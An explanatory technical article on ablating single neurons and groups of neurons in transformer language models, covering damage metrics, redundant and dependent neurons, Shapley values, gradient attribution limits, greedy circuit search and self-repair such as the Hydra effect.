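# Ablating groups of neurons and single neurons in language models

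## What it means to ablate neurons, one or many

Ablation is a way to study a trained neural network by removing part of it, running the rest on the same inputs and measuring what it does worse. The method comes from neuroscience, where experimenters damage a region of the brain to find out what it does. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied it to a small network that recognised handwritten digits with about 94.6% accuracy. They removed the 20 units of its first hidden layer one at a time. Accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points when they removed one unit and by only 1.4 when they removed another.

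Researchers now ablate, or remove, neurons in large language models, which predict the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Removing a single neuron often has almost no effect, but removing several together can have a large one, even when none of them seemed to matter alone.

### The MLP block and its neurons

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and sends that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities for the next token.

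A layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, while the MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately. A neuron is one coordinate of the MLP block's hidden layer. It has three weight vectors of its own, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, call gate, linear input and output. Many other papers call them gate, up and down. Write g, u and d for the three vectors, and x for the residual stream as it enters the block, after a rescaling step. Then:

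activation: a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

contribution to the residual stream: a × d

The dot stands for the dot product, a number that is large when two vectors point in similar directions. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g · x is 2 and u · x is 1.5, SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation a is about 2.64, and the neuron adds 2.64 times d to the residual stream. If u · x is −1.5 instead, the neuron subtracts the same amount. After training, the vector d is the same for every input, and only the multiplier a varies. The block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions.

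This design is called SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026), a paper on making MLP blocks sparser, describes it as the most widely adopted gated variant and lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. "Activation" usually means the whole product a, as in *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), but *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses the word for the SiLU factor alone.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 14,336 neurons per layer (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). That comes to 458,752 neurons, each with 12,288 weights.

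### Removing a neuron, or a set of them

Ablating a neuron means removing its contribution, a × d. The simplest way is to overwrite a with zero while the network runs. Setting all the weights in d to zero gives the same result, because the product is then zero whatever a is. Zeroing g or u also works, since SiLU(0) is 0. Meyes and colleagues zeroed the incoming weights of a unit, which removed it completely because their digit network had no bias terms.

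Editing a weight affects every position in the text, whereas someone who overwrites activations can choose which positions to change. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, intervene only at the last position of a prompt, where the model predicts the next token. Instead of setting an activation to zero, researchers often replace it with the neuron's average activation (mean ablation) or its activation on another input (resample ablation).

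Group ablation means removing several neurons in the same run. Let S be the set of neurons and M some measure of performance, averaged over a chosen collection of prompts. The effect of the group is

Δ(S) = M(intact model) − M(model with S ablated)

A positive Δ(S) means that the group was helping performance, and a negative value means that performance improved without it. When Meyes and colleagues removed one unit, overall accuracy fell by 25.4 points, but accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7. Δ(S) for that unit is therefore positive for overall accuracy but negative for the digit 5, so a value of Δ(S) means little unless its measure, prompts and replacement value are stated.

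For a single neuron j, the set is {j} and the effect of ablating it is Δ({j}). The neurons' contributions a × d add up inside the residual stream, but the definition doesn't guarantee that their effects on the output also add up, so Δ(S) has to be measured in a separate experiment.

### Three measures of the damage

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Suppose a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.70 and "Paris" 0.20, with the remaining 0.10 spread thinly over many other tokens. The table uses invented numbers to show how two ablations might change these probabilities.

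| | Intact | Group A ablated | Group B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Rome" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| All other tokens together | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Top token correct? | yes | yes | yes |
| Logit margin, "Rome" over "Paris" | 1.25 | 0.22 | 1.25 |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the top token is correct. If the intact model gets 180 of 200 prompts right and the ablated model 150, Δ(S) is 15 percentage points. On the Colosseum prompt alone, neither ablation changes accuracy. This insensitivity is a serious weakness when many neurons each contribute a little. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a neuron that contributes can look unimportant because ablating it doesn't make the top token wrong, while another can appear responsible for the whole effect because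 ablating it happens to do so.

The logit margin is the correct token's logit minus the logit of a chosen alternative. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so here it starts at ln(0.70/0.20), or 1.25. Ablating group A lowers it to 0.22, so Δ(A) is 1.03. For a real task in which GPT-2 chooses between two names, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average margin of about 3.5, or odds of roughly 33 to 1. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses a broader version for true-or-false questions, the mean logit of several tokens for the right verdict minus the mean logit of several tokens for the wrong one.

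When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the margin most, because contributions to the residual stream carry over to the logits almost linearly. They don't carry over to probabilities this way. By the authors' estimate, raising a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the margin doesn't capture every change. In group B, "Rome" lost half its probability and the margin stayed the same, because "Paris" lost half as well. The margin can also change only because the wrong answer's logit did, so it helps to look at the two logits separately.

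KL divergence compares the intact and ablated models' whole distributions over next tokens. With p for the intact model's probabilities and q for the ablated model's, it is the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q). For group A, the sum is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.40), or about 0.10; the other tokens add nothing because their probabilities did not change. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It is clearly above zero for group B, and it would also be above zero for an ablation that corrected a mistake, since it measures change of any kind. The intact model's divergence from itself is zero, so with this measure Δ(S) is the divergence that the ablation causes.

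The choice of metric can change the conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) tested which MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL matter for recalling facts. The outputs at the last token of the subject's name looked more important when measured by probability than by logit margin.

### Fine-tuning as a change of weights

A model's weights can be written as one long list, θ. Pre-training on a large body of text produces a base model with weights θ_base. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as instructions with good answers, and produces weights θ_ft. The architecture stays the same, so every neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the base model, and the difference θ_ft − θ_base has one entry for each weight.

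Researchers can swap a neuron's weights between a base model and its fine-tuned version. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a neuron's gate, up and down vectors as one unit and copies the fine-tuned versions into the base model. Weight restoration does the reverse. It returns neurons in the fine-tuned model to their base weights, which undoes the changes from fine-tuning without removing the neurons.

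### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers use this phrase for two separate things, and an ablation experiment can involve both.

A neuron's activation normally stays within a certain range, and the activations of many neurons rise and fall together. Ablation can produce off-distribution activations, meaning values outside those ranges or combinations that don't otherwise occur. Suppose a neuron's activation lies between 1 and 3 on every ordinary input. Setting it to zero removes the information it carried, and it also gives later layers a residual stream unlike any that occurred in training. Some of the damage may come from this unfamiliar residual stream rather than from the lost information.

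Ahmad and colleagues have evidence that the normal range of a neuron's activation matters. They took pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the asserted fact, and moved the activation of one or two key neurons in steps from its value on one statement to its value on the other. Between those values, the contributions of most of the later components they tested changed along a nearly straight line. Well past the second value, the contributions leveled off and no longer followed the line fitted to natural values.

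"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) can also describe test data that differ in kind from the training data, or from the data a researcher used to choose the neurons. For example, someone might choose neurons using encyclopaedia articles and then test on Python code. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's recurring failures. An ablation suppresses a behaviour on the original test prompts, but the finding proves brittle when the prompts change.

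Zeroing a neuron can create off-distribution activations even when the prompt is familiar. This is different from out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which consists of prompts unfamiliar to the model, whether or not any neurons are ablated. When someone ablates neurons and then tests the model on unfamiliar prompts, a drop in the score has at least two possible causes, the ablation and the unfamiliar prompts.

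### What "important" can mean

Calling a neuron important can mean that the model uses it now, that the model could not do without it, or that training put the behaviour being studied there. Each claim needs a different experiment, and one can be true while another is false.

A model uses a neuron if the neuron's contribution changes the output of the intact network. Finding information in a neuron does not show that the model uses it. Joshi and colleagues explain that a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) may recover a concept from a set of neurons even though nothing later in the network depends on it. Output weights do not show use either. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output weights promoted or suppressed words for truth or falsity, and found that some had no effect on the model's verdict and others worked against it. A clearly positive Δ({j}) is better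 evidence that the model was using neuron j, but a value near zero is weak evidence that it was not, because other components can make up for part of the loss.

A neuron or group of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour. It is sufficient if keeping it preserves the behaviour when a stated set of other components is removed. Shilov and colleagues count a group as necessary on a prompt when removing it causes a KL divergence of at least 0.7, and as sufficient when they can remove the other MLP neurons in the same layers and keep the divergence at or below 0.2. They also check that emptying those layers does damage, since otherwise any group would pass as sufficient. Their sufficiency test leaves in place attention, the remaining layers and a few neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, so it shows only that a group is sufficient in combination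 with those components.

Necessity and sufficiency can come apart completely. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. If an output requires both A and B, each is necessary and neither is sufficient alone. If it requires only one of them, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, because the other still does the job. In the latter case a researcher who removes components one at a time finds no effect from A and none from B, although removing the pair would break the output. (Heimersheim and Nanda test sufficiency by a different route: they copy an activation from a run on the original prompt into a run on an altered one and see whether the original answer comes back.)

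Whether training put the behaviour in a neuron depends on how it changed that neuron's weights. A neuron's activation depends on x as well as on g and u, and x depends on every earlier layer. Fine-tuning might change some early neurons and leave a later neuron's three vectors unchanged, yet the later neuron could now have a large activation because its input has changed. Ablating it would then break the new behaviour. Sun and colleagues designed their method to address this problem, since a component may look critical only because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier components. In the digit networks of Meyes and colleagues, the units whose incoming weights had changed most during training did tend to reduce accuracy most when removed. But this was a correlation across 400 units in 20 tiny networks, and it may not hold for any particular neuron in a language model.

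Removing single neurons can be very misleading, as shown by a group of six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. Each neuron is in a different layer, and after the article "an" they promote words that begin with a vowel. For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top continuation is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial". Shilov and colleagues also ablated nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers, then removed the six in every combination. With all six in place, the mean KL divergence from the intact model was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56.

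## Why single-neuron effects do not add up to the effect of the group

The sum of single-neuron effects predicts the effect of a group only if each neuron contributes the same amount whether or not the others are present. Otherwise the sum can be too low or too high, even for a group of two. In the two-neuron examples below, performance is scored from 0 to 1, where the intact model scores 1 and the model with both neurons ablated scores 0.

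### Redundant pairs and dependent pairs

Suppose two neurons can each produce the right answer alone. Ablating either one has an effect of 0, but ablating both has an effect of 1. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains it with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so someone who tests one rock at a time will conclude that neither broke it.

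Now suppose the answer requires both neurons. Removing either one takes the score from 1 to 0, so each single effect is 1. Removing both has the same result, so the joint effect is also 1. The single effects add up to 2, twice the joint effect.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built both kinds of pair into a tiny transformer. Two attention heads each supply a signal of 1, and a later function acts on their sum, x. If that function is max(0, x − 1), the output is 1 with both heads present and 0 if either is removed, so the model needs both. If the function is min(x, 1), the output stays at 1 until both heads are removed. The heads are the same in both versions, so whether they are redundant depends entirely on the later function.

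Both patterns can arise in real transformers. Heimersheim and Nanda associate dependence with components in series and redundancy with components in parallel. If an early neuron matters only because it activates a later one, removing either one eliminates the early neuron's effect on the output. Self-repair, in which later components change their output after an ablation, can also make a neuron look redundant.

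### The interaction between two neurons

The pairwise interaction is the part of the joint effect that the single effects leave unexplained:

I(i,j) = Δ({i,j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j})

For the redundant pair, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For the dependent pair, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If each neuron independently supplies half of the score, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A positive interaction means removing both neurons does more damage than the sum of the single effects, and a negative one means it does less.

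Ablating every pair of neurons can still miss the effect of a larger group. Suppose any one of three neurons is enough for the model to give the right answer. Removing one neuron has no effect, and neither does removing two, so all three pairwise interactions are 0. Only removing all three shows that the model needs the group.

### Saturation, or redundancy that comes from the measure

Neurons can also look redundant when they aren't. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and its logit margin for the correct token is −2, plus 3 for each of three neurons left intact. The probability of the correct token is then 1/(1 + e^−margin).

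| Neurons left | Logit margin | Probability of correct token | Drop in margin | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 3 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 6 | 0.268 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.119 | 9 | 0.880 |

The effects add exactly when measured in the margin: ablating one neuron lowers it by 3, ablating all three lowers it by 9, and every pairwise interaction is 0. In probability, the three single effects add up to about 0.05, while the joint effect is 0.88. The interaction between any two neurons is 0.268 − 2 × 0.017, or about 0.23. Each neuron adds the same amount to the margin whatever the others do, but someone who looked only at probabilities would think the neurons could substitute for one another, because ablating just one barely lowers a probability that starts so close to 1.

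A less confident model can give the opposite impression. If the constant is −8 instead of −2, the intact margin is 1 and the probability starts at 0.731. Removing one neuron lowers it to 0.119, and removing two lowers it to 0.007. The pairwise interaction in probability is about −0.50, so the neurons seem to depend on one another. But the neurons are unchanged, and their interaction in the margin is still 0.

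Accuracy has a similar problem. In the original example, the correct token remains the model's top guess until all three neurons are removed, so the single effects are 0 and the joint effect is 1. Log-probability does not solve this, since Heimersheim and Nanda note that it hardly rises further once the correct answer is the model's top guess. KL divergence from the intact model is not additive either, at about 0.01 after one removal, 0.31 after two and 2.12 after three.

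Shilov and colleagues found six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and used KL divergence to measure the damage from ablating them. Their figures therefore don't show whether the neurons can replace one another or simply add to a margin that was already large. Measuring the margin for each subset of neurons would help distinguish these explanations.

The same doubt applies to some older evidence. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed neurons cumulatively from small image classifiers because removing single neurons often had a negligible effect. They found that removing neurons together often had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, and Meyes and colleagues found the same for pairs of units in their digit network. Amjad and colleagues attributed their result to redundancy, but they measured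 classification error, which changes only when the network's top answer changes. Neurons whose contributions simply add up could therefore produce part of the same pattern.

Switching to the margin removes the distortion from the last step, but not the interactions inside the network. Mueller describes two neurons that both raise the activation of a third, which levels off once either has raised it. This redundancy, called simultaneous overdetermination, would appear in the margin too. When he wrote, it was unclear how common this was in language models. He thought that several causes of the same effect would usually add up, so that each had a measurable effect of its own, and he knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

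### Removing from a working run, restoring in a broken one

An ablation breaks part of a working model. A researcher can also start with a run that gives the wrong answer and repair part of it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising. Both use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Noising is resample ablation that replaces activations in the clean run with values from the corrupted run. Denoising inserts clean activations into the corrupted run.

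Removing one neuron at a time finds both members of a dependent pair but neither member of a redundant pair, and restoring one at a time does the reverse. In the redundant pair, removing one neuron has no effect, but restoring one to a run that lacks both brings back the whole score. In the dependent pair, removing one neuron destroys the score, but restoring one has no effect because the other is still missing.

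Chen and colleagues used this contrast to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. They labelled a connection AND if only the removal search found it, OR if only the restoration search did, and ADDER if both did. As a check, they removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR connection did little. OR connections into the same component also came almost entirely from components that did the same job, as expected if they were backups. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a later paper on post-training, uses the same sorting rule.

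These results are limited because Chen and colleagues studied attention heads and whole MLP blocks, not single neurons, and measured damage by KL divergence, which can make additive contributions look redundant. The labels also depend on how many connections each search returns. If the removal search returns many more than the restoration search, some additive connections are labeled AND, so Chen and colleagues made both searches return about the same number.

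Restoration can also hide earlier steps of a computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring that neuron's activation alone brings the answer back, because the clean activation already reflects the information the head copied. Restoring only the head does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing. Restoring one component at a time would therefore reveal the neuron but not the head, although the intact model needs both.

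Mueller recommends using both kinds of experiment and keeping a component if either one shows an effect. This catches redundant and dependent pairs but still misses some groups. Suppose a model needs any two of three neurons for a behaviour. Removing one neuron has no effect because the other two are enough. Restoring one after all three have been removed also has no effect, because the model needs a second. Yet removing any two destroys the behaviour.

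### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides the joint effect of a group among its members. It comes from game theory, where it is a way of sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to image-recognition networks. Let V(S) be the model's performance when, out of n neurons, only those in S remain. The Shapley value of neuron i is

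φ_i = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. |S| is the number of neurons in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. Equivalently, suppose we remove all n neurons and put them back one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of neuron i is how much the score rises when neuron i is put back, averaged over all possible orders.

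Two neurons can be restored in only two orders. If neuron 1 is restored first, the rise is the effect of restoring it while neuron 2 is still ablated. If it is restored second, the rise equals the effect of ablating neuron 1 alone. Neuron 1's Shapley value is the average of these two rises.

| Pair | Effect of removing one | Effect of restoring one | Joint effect | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
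|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dependent | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

All three pairs get the same Shapley values, even though deleting one neuron of the redundant pair leaves the behaviour intact and deleting one neuron of the dependent pair destroys it. The interaction captures this difference because it is the restoring effect minus the removing effect. The Shapley value hides it by averaging the two effects.

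The shares given by the formula add up to the joint effect. A neuron that never changes the score gets zero, and two neurons that are interchangeable in every context get equal shares. If the performance measure is the sum of two others, each neuron's share is the sum of its shares under those two. Ghorbani and Zou chose the Shapley value because no other division has all of these properties.

But a Shapley value of zero doesn't mean that a neuron is safe to remove. Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that help when both are present or both are absent and do harm when only one is present. Suppose the score is 1 when both are present or both are absent, and 0 when only one is present. Restoring neuron 1 lowers the score by 1 if neuron 2 is absent and raises it by 1 if neuron 2 is present. These changes average to a Shapley value of 0, even though removing neuron 1 from the intact model lowers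 the score from 1 to 0. Removing both neurons leaves the score unchanged, while removing either one alone lowers it by 1, so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2.

The Shapley value can still be useful for finding influential components. Ghorbani and Zou estimated it for 17,216 filters, the units of the convolutional image network Inception-v3. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. The selected filters therefore matter as a group in that network, but the experiment doesn't show which of them are redundant or whether the method would work as well on a language model.

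### How quickly the number of subsets grows

The only sure way to find every joint effect is to test every subset of the group. A group of n neurons has 2^n subsets, because each neuron is either in a given subset or not. The table shows how long testing them all would take on a single prompt at 1,000 subsets a second.

| Neurons | Subsets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 4 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
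| 30 | 1.07 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | 35 years |

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons. Each added neuron doubles the number of subsets, so faster hardware would allow only slightly larger groups. Testing only pairs is also impractical for a whole model. The 458,752 MLP neurons of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 form about 105 billion pairs, which would take more than three years to test at the same rate.

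Shapley values have the same problem, because the exact formula also runs over every subset. Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders of the filters instead. They stopped measuring contributions once too many filters were missing for the network to work, and they spent most of their samples on filters close to the cutoff for the top 100. For most filters in a smaller network, this took fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with about 100,000 for plain random sampling.

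### Why gradient scores miss joint effects

Ablating every neuron one at a time can take too much compute in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted each neuron separately at each position of a 1,024-token prompt. For Chinchilla 70B, a language model from 2022, that gave 2.7 billion possible single ablations. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all these ablations from two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass. The backward pass computes each neuron's gradient, which is how fast the performance measure changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the change in activation that an ablation would make gives the estimated effect.

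The estimate is accurate if the slope stays roughly constant as the activation changes. In the saturation example, it is exact for the margin but far too small for the probability. The slope of the probability at a margin of 7 is about 0.0009, so the estimated effect of removing one neuron is 0.003, while the true effect is 0.017. The three estimates add up to 0.008, about a hundredth of the joint effect of 0.88.

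Redundant neurons are a harder problem. In the toy transformer of Chen and colleagues, x is 2 when both attention heads are active, and the function min(x, 1) is flat there. The gradient method they tested therefore gave each head a score of zero and found neither. Zero is the correct effect of removing either head alone, so a more accurate estimate of single-head effects would also be zero.

Because single-neuron effects don't add up to the group's effect, better gradient methods don't necessarily find more of the neurons that are important jointly. Kramár and colleagues found that gradient methods can miss components where a function is flat or where positive and negative effects nearly cancel. They corrected for both problems, which made the estimates of single effects more reliable. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the remaining error to how the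 rest of the network responds to a change. They added a correction for curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. Applying it in five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

The curvature term for neuron i describes how the slope for i changes with i's own activation. An interaction between i and j depends on how the slope for i changes with j's activation. Zhang and Wang leave out these cross terms because the number of extra calculations would grow with the square of the number of components. As they point out, the omission doesn't affect a ranking of single components, but a researcher who takes the top of that ranking as the group will exclude neurons that matter only together.

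### Why greedy selection finds only part of a group

A greedy search removes one component at a time, permanently if the removal does little damage, and otherwise puts the component back before moving on. Chen and colleagues describe what happens with a redundant pair. Removing the first member changes nothing, so the search leaves it out. Removing the second then destroys the behaviour, so the search puts it back. This is better than testing each component against the intact model, which would find neither member, but the search still finds only the one it tests second.

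The selected set can therefore reproduce the behaviour without including everything that supports it. If a researcher ablates that set in the full model, the omitted member remains and can sustain the behaviour. Chen and colleagues also found that repeated searches gave different circuits. On a task in which GPT-2 small chooses between two names, they compared circuits of 1,000 connections from searches with different random seeds. Circuits from greedy searches that used only removal differed from one another by about 22 more connections, on average, than circuits from searches that combined removal and restoration.

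A search can also build the set to ablate by adding, at each step, the neuron whose removal does the most extra damage. With a redundant pair, removing either neuron at the first step does no damage, so the measurements give no basis for picking either. If any one of six neurons is enough to maintain the model's performance, the search finds no damage from removing any of them until five are already gone.

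Even if neurons are rarely perfect substitutes and each has a small effect of its own, testing them one at a time can miss them because, according to Mueller, researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some cutoff. He also argues that these omissions matter, since some kinds of behaviour may have more backup than others, and single-component searches would then systematically overlook those kinds.

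Yavuz tried to reduce this problem when choosing groups of 12. Six were the neurons with the strongest measured single effects, and the other six were the next strongest by gradient estimate, so that a neuron with a weak measured effect could still be included. He acknowledges that both criteria favour neurons that matter individually and may miss neurons that matter only in combination. Testing every subset of the 12 reveals any interaction among them, but not interactions with neurons outside the group.

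Kramár and colleagues set aside the components with high scores, then patch random subsets of the rest to estimate how large any missed effects could be. This works less well for neurons that matter only when patched together, because a subset must contain all of them to show their effect. A random half of the neurons contains both members of a given redundant pair about one time in four, but all six members of a given group of six only about one time in 64.

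## How a language model compensates when part of it is removed

Ablating a neuron can do little damage for two reasons. In passive redundancy, other neurons were already making the same contribution and continue to make it at the same strength. In self-repair, components in later layers change their outputs after the ablation, which partly compensates for the missing contribution. Their outputs can change while the model's weights stay the same because later components read from the residual stream, which no longer contains the ablated neuron's contribution.

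### Direct and total effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) detected self-repair by comparing two measures from causal inference. The total effect of an ablation, which Δ(S) measures, is the change in the output when all later components respond to the ablation. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its output from the intact model. It includes only what the ablated component itself adds to the logits, so researchers can calculate it without running the ablation.

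The table uses invented numbers to show how a neuron P can have a large direct effect and a small total effect.

| Contribution to the logit margin | Intact | P ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron P | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Later neuron that opposes P | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Later backup neuron | 0.3 | 1.0 | +0.7 |
| Everything else | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Logit margin | 4.5 | 3.9 | −0.6 |

The direct effect is a drop of 2.0, but the total effect is a drop of only 0.6. The difference, 1.4, is self-repair. Half of it comes from the opposing neuron subtracting less, and half from the backup neuron adding more.

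A component can also have a large total effect but a small direct one. McGrath and colleagues found this in early layers, which affect the output almost entirely through later layers. A small direct effect is therefore not evidence that a component is unimportant.

### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 prompts to complete with a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token. They then ablated one layer at a time at the last position of the prompt, replacing its output with values from 15 other prompts.

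When researchers ablated the attention block of layer 18, the attention block of layer 20 contributed much more to the logit than before. The contributions of most other attention blocks barely changed. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

The later MLP blocks responded differently. In the intact model, many of them lowered the logit of the top token, which the team called erasure. After the ablation, they lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, stronger attention and weaker erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention contributed more after early ablations, but by layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLP blocks. At that layer, a straight line fitted to the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

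Researchers who had found similar backups in GPT-2 small suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the remaining parts might learn to compensate. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. Dropout might still strengthen self-repair in models that use it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so favour robust networks.

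### Repair after removing a single attention head

Removing a whole attention block is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) therefore ablated single attention heads, the units that make up an attention block, on ordinary text. They tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, usually on a million tokens. Because a typical head matters on few tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

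Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For one head in Pythia-410M, the direct effect was large on some tokens but had no clear relation to how much the logit fell after ablation. On some tokens the repair exceeded the direct effect, so the model did better without the head. The average repair rate can therefore be a poor predictor of repair on a particular prompt.

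Rushing and Nanda think researchers can still find the most important heads when repair is incomplete, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. Heads near the cutoff for importance are more likely to be misclassified, especially if some have more backup than others.

### How the final normalization produces repair

Some of the heads that showed repair were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. That model runs each layer's attention and MLP blocks in parallel, so no other block comes after those heads. Only LayerNorm, the rescaling that the model applies before it computes the logits, could have compensated for their removal.

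LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Here is how that can reduce the damage from an ablation, with invented numbers:

1. The residual stream contains 510 units in the direction that favours the correct token over an alternative. S is 51, so the logit margin is 510/51 = 10.
2. One head supplies 25.5 of those units. Its direct effect is 25.5/51 = 0.5.
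3. Ablating the head leaves 484.5 units. It also shortens the residual stream, because the head's output pointed partly in the same direction as the rest. S falls to 50.
4. The new margin is 484.5/50 = 9.69. It has dropped by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula, where S′ is the factor after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

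For the margin in the example, this gives 0.02 × 10 + 1.02 × (−0.5), or −0.31. The first term is the repair from enlarging everything that remains, and the second is the head's own loss, also slightly enlarged.

No component has taken over the head's function here, since contributions unrelated to the head grow by the same 2%. Apart from any bias term, the final rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor. It can therefore reduce a fall in the margin, but it can't turn a wrong top token back into the right one.

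In Pythia-160M, resample ablation of one head lowered S on about 91% of the selected tokens, and zero ablation lowered it on all of them. This kind of repair therefore depends partly on the value that replaces the head's output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 because the raw values were too extreme to average. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example above, LayerNorm repairs 38% of the direct effect but accounts for all of the self-repair. They treat the 30% as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

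Two later papers found a smaller role for normalization, each on one narrow task. Ahmad and colleagues used true-or-false questions and attributed at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalization. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing ten attention heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which about 0.14 came from normalization.

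### Erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda also traced MLP erasure to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP block of Pythia-160M and looked for the neuron that repaired the most on each token. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the top repairing neuron restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although the block has 11,008 neurons.

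Which neurons compensate for an ablation depends on the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The top few neurons also account for only part of the model's response to the ablation. By a rough estimate, about 40% of the neurons in the last block changed their direct effects by small amounts, many of which cancelled out.

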